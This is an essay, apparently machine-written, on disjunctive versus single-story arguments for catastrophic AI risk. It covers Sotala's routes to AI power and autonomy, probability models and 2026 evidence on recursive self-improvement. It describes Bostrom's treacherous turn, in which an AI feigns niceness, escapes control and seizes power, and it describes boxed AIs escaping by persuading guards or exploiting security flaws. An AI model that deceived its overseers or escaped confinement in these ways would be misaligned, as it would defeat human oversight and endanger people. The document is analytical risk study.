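# Disjunctive arguments for catastrophic AI risk: many routes to disaster against a single story

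## The single takeover story and the logic of "and" and "or"

A disjunctive argument for catastrophic AI risk is that AI could cause a disaster in several different ways, any one of which would be enough. A single-story argument instead relies on one specific sequence of events leading to catastrophe. It fails if any step in the sequence fails, but a disjunctive argument can lose one route and still stand because the others don't depend on it.

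Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from Kaj Sotala, who wrote on the subject between 2016 and 2018 with support from the Foundational Research Institute. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a short guide to the longest of these pieces, he counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause at least ten million deaths.

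### The classic takeover

Most early discussion of AI catastrophe assumed a single story. In Sotala's summary, a research group develops an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. An AGI is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It is called hard if it happens too fast for people to intervene and soft if it is slow enough that they can.

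The takeover story relies on an older idea, which I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good was hopeful about this and thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

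Later writers worried about the proviso. In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) treated the explosion as a problem of speed. An AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, because each gain in ability also makes it better at rewriting the code that produces that ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made the sequence part of the definition, describing an intelligence explosion as "a chain of events" that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

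The most elaborate version is Nick Bostrom's, in his book *Superintelligence* of 2014. In *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace divides his takeover scenario into four phases:

1. Researchers make a "seed" AI, which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and sets off an intelligence explosion, perhaps picking up along the way whatever it lacked in hacking, strategy or social manipulation.
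3. It prepares covertly. It works out a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". He argues that an AI without this advantage may conceal any plan its sponsor would resist, and act only once nobody can resist. He calls this betrayal a treacherous turn. An AI that already has the advantage doesn't need to conceal its plan.

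*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) summarises the argument that leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. A lead of that size is not normally enough to take over the world. But if progress accelerates steeply during takeoff, a project that starts only slightly behind can be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. The single takeover story therefore depends heavily on a hard takeoff, and the faster the takeoff, the smaller the head start a project needs.

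### A chain of events, each of which must occur

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* sets out to answer critics who say that the case for AI risk relies on a sequence of events that must all occur. In their account, the AI has to escape from containment, then become powerful enough to take over the world, and do this fast enough that nobody notices in time. Anyone who doubts one of these events has grounds to doubt the outcome.

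Readers of Bostrom's book doubted different links in the argument. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes in a review of the book, doubted the intelligence explosion. In his view, intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules. There is no one place to improve it, and he could see no plausible way for one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world.

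Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, questioned the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A supercomputer's relation to a human might be like a human's relation to a mouse, but it might also be like an elephant's.

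Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubted that one team would gain a decisive advantage. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that small groups usually sell or lease their inventions because an invention is worth more when more people use it. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

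The takeover story also depends on the machine's aims. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes a hard takeoff in which an android AGI named Tóngzhì redesigns itself into a kind of demigod and leaves humanity more or less alone. The speed of a takeoff doesn't rule out this ending, so the catastrophe requires a further premise, that nothing guarantees that such a powerful machine will have benign aims. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom in Issues in Science and Technology, lists this premise as a separate part of the case.

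The classic takeover story requires every step to hold, so one sound objection is enough to defeat it. If Hanson is right about self-improvement, the takeover does not happen, even if Davis is wrong about power. But none of the objections is an argument that advanced AI is safe. Christiano's counts against one small group or one machine taking over the world, but has little bearing on a world in which thousands of organisations hand their affairs to very capable systems.

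### Burdensome details

Sotala concedes that critics are right to complain that the usual scenarios carry "lots of burdensome details." The phrase comes from a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky and is based on the conjunction fallacy, a finding from the psychology of judgment.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) begins with a simple law of probability. The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens, because every case in which both happen is a case in which B happens. This holds whether or not A and B are related, but people still violate it. In the best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and then chose whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second.

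An experiment on forecasters bears more directly on stories about the future. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups used a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

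A minor objection to the design is that no forecaster saw both versions. Those who read about Poland were given a plausible cause that the others may never have considered, and a person who learns of a new way for something to happen may sensibly raise their estimate. The Linda test avoids this problem because every student compared the two statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that people naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, and that this higher, conditional figure raises their estimate of both events happening.

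The two averages cannot both be right. The usual explanation is that the invasion story made people too confident, but the forecasters who saw only the bare outcome may also have been too dismissive, because they did not list the ways in which two hostile superpowers might break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by telling scenarios will favour an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. For AI risk, this bias therefore leads people to overestimate how likely the vivid takeover story is and to underestimate how likely disaster is by other routes.

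Yudkowsky applied the finding to forecasts of technology. His *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers to think of a favourite futurist and count the details added to the predictions. Each detail can make the future sound more plausible while making it less probable. Elsewhere he gives the example of a forecast in which a nanotechnological war begins when China refuses to abide by an arms agreement. The forecaster may have excellent reasons to expect an arms race but still needs a separate reason for naming China. Evidence for one part of a forecast does not support the other parts just because they appear in the same story.

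Forecasters can avoid this problem by leaving out details they cannot support. As the Alignment Forum's *burdensome details* puts it, "all the details you make no claim about can be summed over". A prediction that an AI will talk a guard into connecting it to the internet is only as probable as that one event. A prediction that the AI will get out of its makers' control has the combined probability of that event and every software flaw, theft or deliberate release that would also let it out. The broader prediction is already a disjunctive claim, even if it doesn't contain the word "or".

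### Conjunctive, disjunctive and mixed models

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines both kinds of risk model in terms of a disaster D and conditions C1, C2 and so on.

In a conjunctive model the disaster happens only if all of the conditions hold:

D = C1 and C2 and … and Cn

The disaster is then at most as probable as the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough:

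D = C1 or C2 or … or Cn

If any one condition is enough to cause the disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The entry's examples from the AI literature are Joseph Carlsmith's model, which joins six conditions by "and", and Nate Soares's, which joins its conditions by "or". Both forms are simplifications, according to the entry, and real disasters tend to have mixed structures. An example is D = (C1 and C2) or C3, where the disaster happens if C1 and C2 both occur or if C3 occurs.

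The classic takeover fits the conjunctive form. One way of cutting it up gives six conditions:

- someone builds an AGI;
- it improves itself to superintelligence;
- its aims conflict with human interests;
- it gets free of its makers;
- it stays undetected until it has a decisive strategic advantage;
- it uses the advantage to take over.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a probability of 80% and that they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so someone who is quite confident of every step should still think the story probably won't happen. The calculation also works without independence if each 80% is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened.

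Now take four independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of only 10%. It is easiest to work out the chance of escaping all of them, which is 0.9 multiplied by itself four times, or about 66%. The chance that at least one route leads to disaster is what remains:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

So a person who thinks each route is improbable should still put the chance of disaster at about one in three, which is higher than the chance of the chain in which every step was likely.

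Both results assume the events are independent. Without that assumption, the separate probabilities only give a range for the combined probability. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at least that of the most likely event and at most the sum of all their probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger). The probability that every step in a chain happens is at most that of the least likely step and at least 100% minus the sum of the steps' chances of failure (or zero, if that sum is more than 100%).

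| Model | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conditions at 80%, all needed | 26% | 0% | 80% |
| Four routes at 10%, any one enough | 34% | 10% | 40% |

The combined probability of the four routes is 40% if no two can happen together, and 10% if they always happen together, since they are then effectively one route. Working out where the real routes lie between these extremes requires facts about AI and its makers, not just arithmetic. The range for the six-step chain is wider, from 0% to 80%. The total is 80% if the steps all succeed or fail together. It can be as low as 0% because each step fails a fifth of the time, and six such failures can cover every case if they rarely overlap.

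Each route usually has several steps of its own, so a realistic disjunctive model is a set of chains joined by "or", with the steps in each chain joined by "and". This can sharply lower the total probability. If each of the four routes needs six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, then each route has a probability of about 1.6%, and the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 6%.

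### Likely disaster and difficult prevention

People who call AI risk disjunctive may be making either of two claims. The first is that there are so many ways for things to go wrong that the total probability of disaster is high. The second is that closing one route to disaster leaves the rest open, since each is enough by itself. People often make both claims together, but neither follows from the other.

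Whether a risk is disjunctive or conjunctive does not determine how large it is or how hard any particular step is to prevent. Four independent routes to disaster at 0.1% each give a disjunctive risk of about 0.4%, and closing one route would leave three quarters of it. Six independent steps that must all occur, at 98% each, give a conjunctive risk of about 89%, though reliably preventing any one step would remove all of it.

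The form of the argument does determine how much one success reduces the risk. In the chain with six steps at 80%, making any one step impossible takes the risk from 26% to zero, and halving the probability of one step halves the total risk. With four routes at 10%, making one impossible takes the risk from 34% to 27%. Closing a second leaves 19%, and closing a third leaves 10%. With several routes, the "and" applies to safety, because avoiding disaster means avoiding the first route and the second and the third and the fourth.

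Sotala writes that blocking one pathway is not enough to control AI systems, because "they all need to be dealt with". He gives no probabilities for the pathways in that post, and a reader who finds every one of them far-fetched can accept the structure of his argument and still think the total probability is small. Even so, the structure matters in practice. A laboratory might build a container that no AI could escape, which would break the classic takeover at its fourth link, but the container would not help if the AI's owner decided to let it out.

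## Routes to power: sudden or gradual, one AI or many (Sotala, 2016–2017)

Sotala took his first set of routes from *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy. It came out as a report in 2013, and a physics journal later published a version of it (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). Most of the survey catalogues proposals for making AGI safe, such as regulating research, confining the machines or giving them human values. A few pages before the proposals explain why AGI might be dangerous, and Sotala built his disjunctive posts on those pages.

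The survey describes two ways for AGIs to become a threat. People could rely on them for more and more work and decisions, until replacing them is no longer practical. Or AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. In the survey's sense, an AGI has power if it runs a company or does countless small jobs that the company can't function without, so it can become powerful without seizing anything. A powerful AGI could cause human extinction even if it were only indifferent to human survival, not hostile.

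Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey borrows the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff from Bugaj and Goertzel, who called a takeoff hard only if it took months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended this to "a few years or less", because even a few years might be too short for society to react. They would therefore 
count a three-year takeoff as hard, though it was soft under the earlier definition.

### Three sudden routes and a gradual one

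In his first post of April 2016, Sotala asks how an AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. He gives four answers, three of which involve a sudden jump in power.

In a hardware overhang, computers become powerful enough to run an AGI before anybody knows how to write one. When somebody finds the right algorithm, a large stock of cheap hardware is already available to run it, perhaps as thousands or millions of copies that think faster than people. The AI doesn't have to improve itself, but hardware has to get well ahead of software, and the software then has to improve in one large step. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a long series of 1% upgrades would give a much more gradual transition than one upgrade from chimpanzee level to human level.

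The survey's figures show how uncertain the size of an overhang is. Bostrom estimated the brain's capacity at about 10^17 operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10^16, though in a unit that doesn't convert exactly. That machine had roughly the capacity of a tenth of a brain by Bostrom's estimate, or of a hundred brains by Moravec's.

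In a speed explosion, an AI that thinks at a human pace designs a faster computer for itself, then runs on that computer and designs the next one in less time. If the first design takes two years and each generation doubles the AI's speed, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, which never add up to more than four years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but by then the AI might be doing most tasks far faster than people.

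This calculation leaves out the time it takes to build each computer. If people need a year to manufacture every generation, ten generations take more than ten years however fast the AI thinks. Sotala therefore said that a rapid speed explosion requires machines to do much of the manufacturing. He thought they might already be doing so by the time anyone develops AGI, and said that better software could in principle produce the same speed-up.

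In an intelligence explosion, the AI becomes a better thinker rather than a faster one. The survey adopts Yudkowsky's argument for it, including his contrast with humans, who have improved their thinking somewhat but have never been able to rewrite the algorithms in their brains. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an explosion can happen only if there are powerful improvements to find and making them considerably speeds up the search for more.

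In the gradual route, AI gains power by replacing human workers. A firm replaces a worker when a machine can do the job about as well for less money. Today's narrow AI often needs major changes before it can take on a new task, so it first takes over the jobs that suit it. The remaining jobs need flexibility, and as they become a larger share of the economy, the reward for building a more general AI grows. Machines take over decisions along with the work, until they run large parts of society.

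This route can unfold slowly and in the open, but it requires that the AIs stop serving people's interests at some point (Sotala says only that they "might not remain docile forever") and that people be unable to take the work back. Other writers have since developed a version of this route called gradual disempowerment.

Sotala stresses that the four routes are not mutually exclusive. An overhang could contribute to a speed explosion, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, which could speed up hardware design again. An AI that had gained power slowly could also find a way to suddenly become far more powerful, and it would do so from an already strong position. All four routes begin after somebody has built a general AI, so they are separate only from that point on.

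Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that a takeoff must be either soft or hard. It could be soft for ten years and then turn hard because of a breakthrough in hardware. It could also turn hard as machines take over more of the research. If people do half the work and machines do the rest almost instantly, research takes half as long as it would with people alone. If people do only 1%, it takes a hundredth as long. Automating the first half of the work therefore doubles the pace, and automating nearly all of the second half makes it fifty times faster again. The survey gives this second gain as ninety-nine times, which is correct only in comparison with research that people do entirely by themselves. People who had watched the first half go smoothly might wrongly conclude that they had plenty of time.

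### One AI or several

The classic takeover story has one AI in it. In another post of April 2016, Sotala, in *AI risk model*, asks when that would be realistic. He thought it unlikely that one group could stay far ahead of everyone else, given how fierce the competition in AI already was, but he listed some conditions that could keep the number of AIs small:

- The crucial insight is so hard to come by that competitors take a long time to find it.
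- AGI needs so much hardware that only a few organisations can afford to run it.
- Governments regulate development effectively. The writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that this might be feasible because a small number of factories make the world's chips.
- The takeoff is so short that the first AI to cross some threshold dominates the others before they can catch up.

Any one of these would be enough. In Sotala's model, a large number of AIs requires both a long takeoff and open competition. He wasn't sure about the secret insight, and wrote a note to himself in the post, asking how often this had happened outside a niche field. He also considered the huge datasets that only companies such as Google and Facebook had at the time, but gave them little weight because he expected an AGI to learn from much less data.

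Successful containment could increase the number of AIs, since other projects would have time to catch up while the first AIs were contained. More projects also mean more chances of an escape. If each project independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of ten projects does so is about 40%.

Competition may also favor careless developers over careful ones, because safety measures take time and may make an AI less effective. If there are only a few AIs, their developers might have time to work on the systems' values, but they might not use it.

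Several AIs might also share the same goals, most likely because the same organisation built them. None of them would have to be superintelligent if they could coordinate much better than people do. Sotala thought that if they shared all their information, it would be hard to say whether they were many AIs or one AI with many parts.

Sotala found it "highly unobvious" that AIs with conflicting goals would be safer because humanity could play them off against each other, as some people hope. He thought that humans might get caught in the crossfire, and that superintelligent AIs were more likely to play humans off against each other than the reverse. He also mentioned Bostrom's point that even simple programs interact in ways nobody expects, as they did in the Flash Crash, a sudden stock market collapse in 2010 to which automated trading contributed.

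Sotala's readers disagreed about whether several AIs would keep each other in check. One added that the extra AIs might have worse values than the original. Another defended checks and balances because the makers of a single all-powerful AI would have to get it exactly right the first time. When a reader proposed keeping people at the points where different AIs connect, Sotala replied that systems waiting for slow humans would lose to more autonomous ones. His doubts are convincing for AIs that can outwit everybody, but less so for weaker systems used to check each other's work, because people wouldn't have to outmanoeuvre a superintelligence.

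### A takeoff by a community of AIs

In *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (January 2017), Sotala discussed an objection to the idea that one AI could overtake the world by improving itself. Hanson and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had made similar arguments, but Sotala found the version in Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* most compelling.

Vinding starts from what people mean by intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected 70 definitions and summed most of them up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That ability depends on tools in a broad sense, including the brain's capacity for language, body parts such as vocal cords, physical devices, ideas learned from other people, and the division of labour in an economy where no single person could make even a pencil.

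Without the tools that society provides, a human is not much more capable than a chimpanzee. Vinding writes that thirty humans living alone have about as little control over the earth as thirty chimpanzees. Humans are powerful because they accumulate knowledge through language and millions of them cooperate. An AI that matched one human would therefore have gained very little. To wipe out humanity, it would need capabilities comparable to those of human society, and the easiest way to get them would be to work with people peacefully.

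Hall had reached a similar conclusion through economics in the paper *Engineering Utopia*. While an AI improves itself, the rest of the economy is improving too, including at building AI. An AI that tried to do everything alone would fall behind, so it does better to concentrate on what it is best at and buy everything else.

But the same reasoning allows a collective takeoff, in which AIs as a group leave humanity behind although no single AI is far ahead of the others. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person might wait what feels like an hour for another such mind to finish a job, but what feels like about six weeks for a human to finish it. Fast AIs would therefore come to trade mostly with each other. Hall imagined an AI economy that starts with the equivalent of 30,000 humans and reaches about 5 billion a decade later, which means doubling about every seven months.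 He thought people could not oversee such a community in real time, because a "cultural revolution" might spread through it worldwide within minutes.

In Vinding's argument, the AIs have a reason to cooperate with people only as long as people have something the AIs need. His best candidate is tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. He argued that most of it can't be worked out from principles and anyone who wants it has to learn by trial and error.

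Sotala replied that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which was quickly becoming one of AI's strengths. Computers were already better than people at recognising faces, one of Vinding's own examples. DeepMind's software had just improved the efficiency of power use in Google's data centres by 15%, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. Machine learning needed enormous datasets, with a rule of thumb of 10 million labelled examples for human-level performance, but profitable results would encourage companies to install more sensors and collect more data. Businesses would also reorganise themselves around AI, and would then no longer need to know how their employees used to do things. Amazon's warehouses, for example, already stored goods in an order that made little sense to the workers, who went where the software sent them.

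Data centres are an easy case because they are full of sensors and need little manual work. Sotala also assumed that this process would run for several decades before AGI arrived. If AGI comes sooner, more of the know-how will still be in people's heads, and the AIs will have reason to trade with them for longer.

In a comment under the post, Vadim Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, pointed out that nobody knows how intelligence scales. The first superhuman AGI might be weaker than human society, but it might also be far stronger, because each person added to a society brings less benefit as communication and coordination become harder. An AGI would also start with everything humanity has learned. Kosoy thought it might cooperate at first, but only until it had prepared a better alternative.

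The other comment was about manufacturing. Sotala had acknowledged that thinking fast doesn't help make physical things, and that AIs might as well order those from humans, but he didn't return to the point in his conclusion. The commenter thought slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and that a takeoff might even need several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments.

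### The strength of the feedback loop in 2026

Few measurements supported these arguments in 2017. By 2026, AI companies were using their own models for much of their research, and economists could begin to estimate how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

The most careful attempt is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. In simplified form, their condition is:

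return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

If the product is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect dies out. If it is above 1, each leads to a larger one. They estimate the three parts as follows:

1. The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They assume that both triple every year, which gives a value of 1.
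2. The effect of AI on research is the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes slightly more capable. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this number.
3. The effect of algorithms on AI is about 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

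To see how far off this is, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of that model. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

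The result depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.) Putting these figures into the same formula, and treating each gain as the result of the same 16 points, gives very different strengths for the loop:

| Gain in research productivity | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
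|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, and it uses the most generous figure for both inputs. It probably also overstates the strength, since research effort may have grown more than threefold in the same period. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, one disputed input can move the result across the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

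In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the bottom row of the table if his measure is comparable. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

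METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, using interviews, confidential research and data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year, but it judged that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

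An acceleration of this size doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. With a strength of 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, so the total effect is twice that of the original. Burtsev (2026) uses his own model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* to argue more generally that money, people and computers alone can produce fast progress, while a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

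### How the evidence bears on each route

The hardware overhang looks less likely than it did in 2016, at least in its original form. Sotala imagined powerful computers that nobody knew how to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, so its hardware was already in use. Software hasn't improved in one large step either. The computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average factor of about 2.5 a year.

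Many of the better algorithms also work best at large scale, so even a sudden leap in software might have to wait for more hardware. But researchers may have found these algorithms only because they were building ever larger models. In that case, a shortage of hardware might lead them to other improvements.

A speed explosion through better chips is still limited by manufacturing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because factories have to be built. The commenter who objected to Sotala on these grounds was right about hardware, but the objection is much weaker against software that improves software.

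This makes a software intelligence explosion the most plausible of the sudden routes, though most of the estimates above put the loop below the threshold. Its speed would also be limited. In Burtsev's model, an improvement can help research only after it reaches the next generation of AI. If every improvement leads to two of the same size and a generation takes six months, the effect can't double faster than every six months, however much research the company does. A takeoff in days would need generations that last hours or days.

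An acceleration might also stop early, because AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, then falls no further until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. An AI could then become superhuman at improving algorithms but remain mediocre at much of what a takeover requires, although a narrow ability might be dangerous enough by itself.

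The gradual route is well under way inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It has barely started elsewhere. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Vinding's point about tacit knowledge may help explain the gap, since programming leaves an unusually complete written record.

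Even AI research relies on tacit knowledge. Researchers call it taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and Cunningham and colleagues say a lack of it could be a bottleneck. But in Anthropic's own tests in April 2026, its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's models of the year before. This supports Sotala's reply to Vinding, at least in a field where companies have strong reasons to record what their experts do.

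Hall's growth rate also looks less extravagant now. His AI economy grows about 3.3-fold a year, and by one estimate in the paper the world's AI computing capacity is growing at the same rate. Computing capacity is not a workforce, and people still build the factories, so the match shows only that physical expansion at this speed is possible for a while. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. In reality, this would mean that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. This is too slow for the classic takeover story but much faster than the several decades the commenter thought possible.

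It is harder to tell whether such a takeoff would produce one dominant AI or many. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other, each is below the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1. This is close to Hall's idea of a community that takes off collectively, except that Burtsev's laboratories still include human researchers. Cutting the exchange between the laboratories would end the acceleration.

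Cunningham and colleagues warn that if the loop is strong enough inside a single company, a small lead in technical skill could grow into a large lead in power over the world. Sotala's expectation that competition would prevent a single dominant AI therefore depends on how much of each improvement stays with the company that made it.

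## Routes to autonomy: why people might let an AI act freely

An AI that has become powerful by one of the routes in Sotala's first post still needs some way to act on the world. A common argument for not worrying is that people will keep the AI confined, or "boxed", on a computer with no connection to anything important, and only let it answer questions.

In his second post of April 2016, Sotala describes three ways this argument could fail. The AI might escape, somebody might release it, or it might stay in the box while people do whatever it recommends. Only an escape requires an AI that can outwit its guards.

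In *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, a Polish translation of the chapter that grew out of these posts, Sotala (2024) divides confinement into two problems. The technical problem is to build a box that holds the AI but still lets useful information out. The social problem is to make sure that everyone who could open the box wants to keep it shut. Confinement works only if people solve both, and Sotala writes mostly about the social one.

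### Escape

An intelligent enough AI might escape confinement by persuading a person to help it or by finding a weakness in the security around it. Philosophers such as David Chalmers had already discussed this at length. Sotala notes that they rarely claim confidently that people could confine a much smarter mind against its will, though he doesn't claim that doing so is impossible. A careful designer might give the AI a motive to stay confined and also add safeguards that monitor it, so that it could escape only if both failed.

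A box becomes less secure as the AI inside it becomes more useful. Nobody would pay to build an AI and then never use its output, but every answer gives the AI a chance to influence the person who reads it. An AI that does a job, such as writing software, also needs more access than one that only answers questions.

### Reasons to release an AI

Even perfect confinement protects people only from the AI that is confined. If one group confines its AI and another later frees a similar one, the first group's caution achieves little. In 2016, Sotala gave four reasons why someone might free an AI, and he added crime and terrorism in his 2018 list.

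The most ordinary reason is profit. A business might do better with an AI in charge, since the AI could think faster than human managers, take in more information at once and waste no effort on office politics. Once some firms hand over decisions to AIs, their competitors have to follow or lose business, and each firm then wants an AI that needs less supervision than its rivals' AIs.

The risk of very expensive mistakes is one reason not to give an AI real authority. Sotala's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Trading firms still rely on software to handle enormous sums, so he concluded that some companies would also accept the risk of an autonomous AI if the likely profit were large enough. He thought startups would be more willing to do this than large, established companies. The example may understate the problem, because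 Knight Capital lost its own money, and a company whose AI would mostly harm other people has less reason to be careful.

Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala reports that the US military wanted to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person has to order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where the robot acts and the person intervenes only if something goes wrong. In the chapter he adds three reasons from the philosopher Robert Sparrow:

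- Remotely piloted drones depend on communication links that an enemy can jam.
- Air combat already demands decisions at the limit of human reaction speed.
- Routine drone work is so dull that it contributes to accidents, and the operators' pay and training are expensive.

Sotala warns that without enough regulation, governments and businesses could end up in a race to the bottom, each giving up a little more human control to get ahead of the others.

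An autonomous AI might not even need an owner. According to the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, whom Sotala cites, a person in the United States can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts an AI in charge of it, and then withdraw. Sotala imagines someone starting many such companies with a little money each. The founder could lose only that money. If some of the companies undercut established competitors, the competitors would have to consider giving their own AIs more control.

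Companies like this would also be useful to criminals. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argues that if a person gives an AI a general goal such as making a profit, and the AI itself decides to commit a crime, prosecutors may be unable to charge the person with anything more serious than recklessness. People who carry out a terrorist attack put their own lives at risk, whereas a company run by an AI risks only the money it spends. Most terrorists don't want to destroy the world, but Sotala mentions ecological and religious extremists who might. The usual argument requires the AI to develop aims that its maker never intended, but that step is unnecessary if the maker already wants something harmful.

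Other people might release an AI for its own sake. The philosopher David Gunkel raised the question of moral rights for machines, and anyone who believes in such rights may think it wrong to confine an AI. A designer might also come to see the AI as something like a child. Sotala thought this could happen even if the designer knew the AI couldn't suffer, so the motive doesn't require the AI to have any real interest in freedom.

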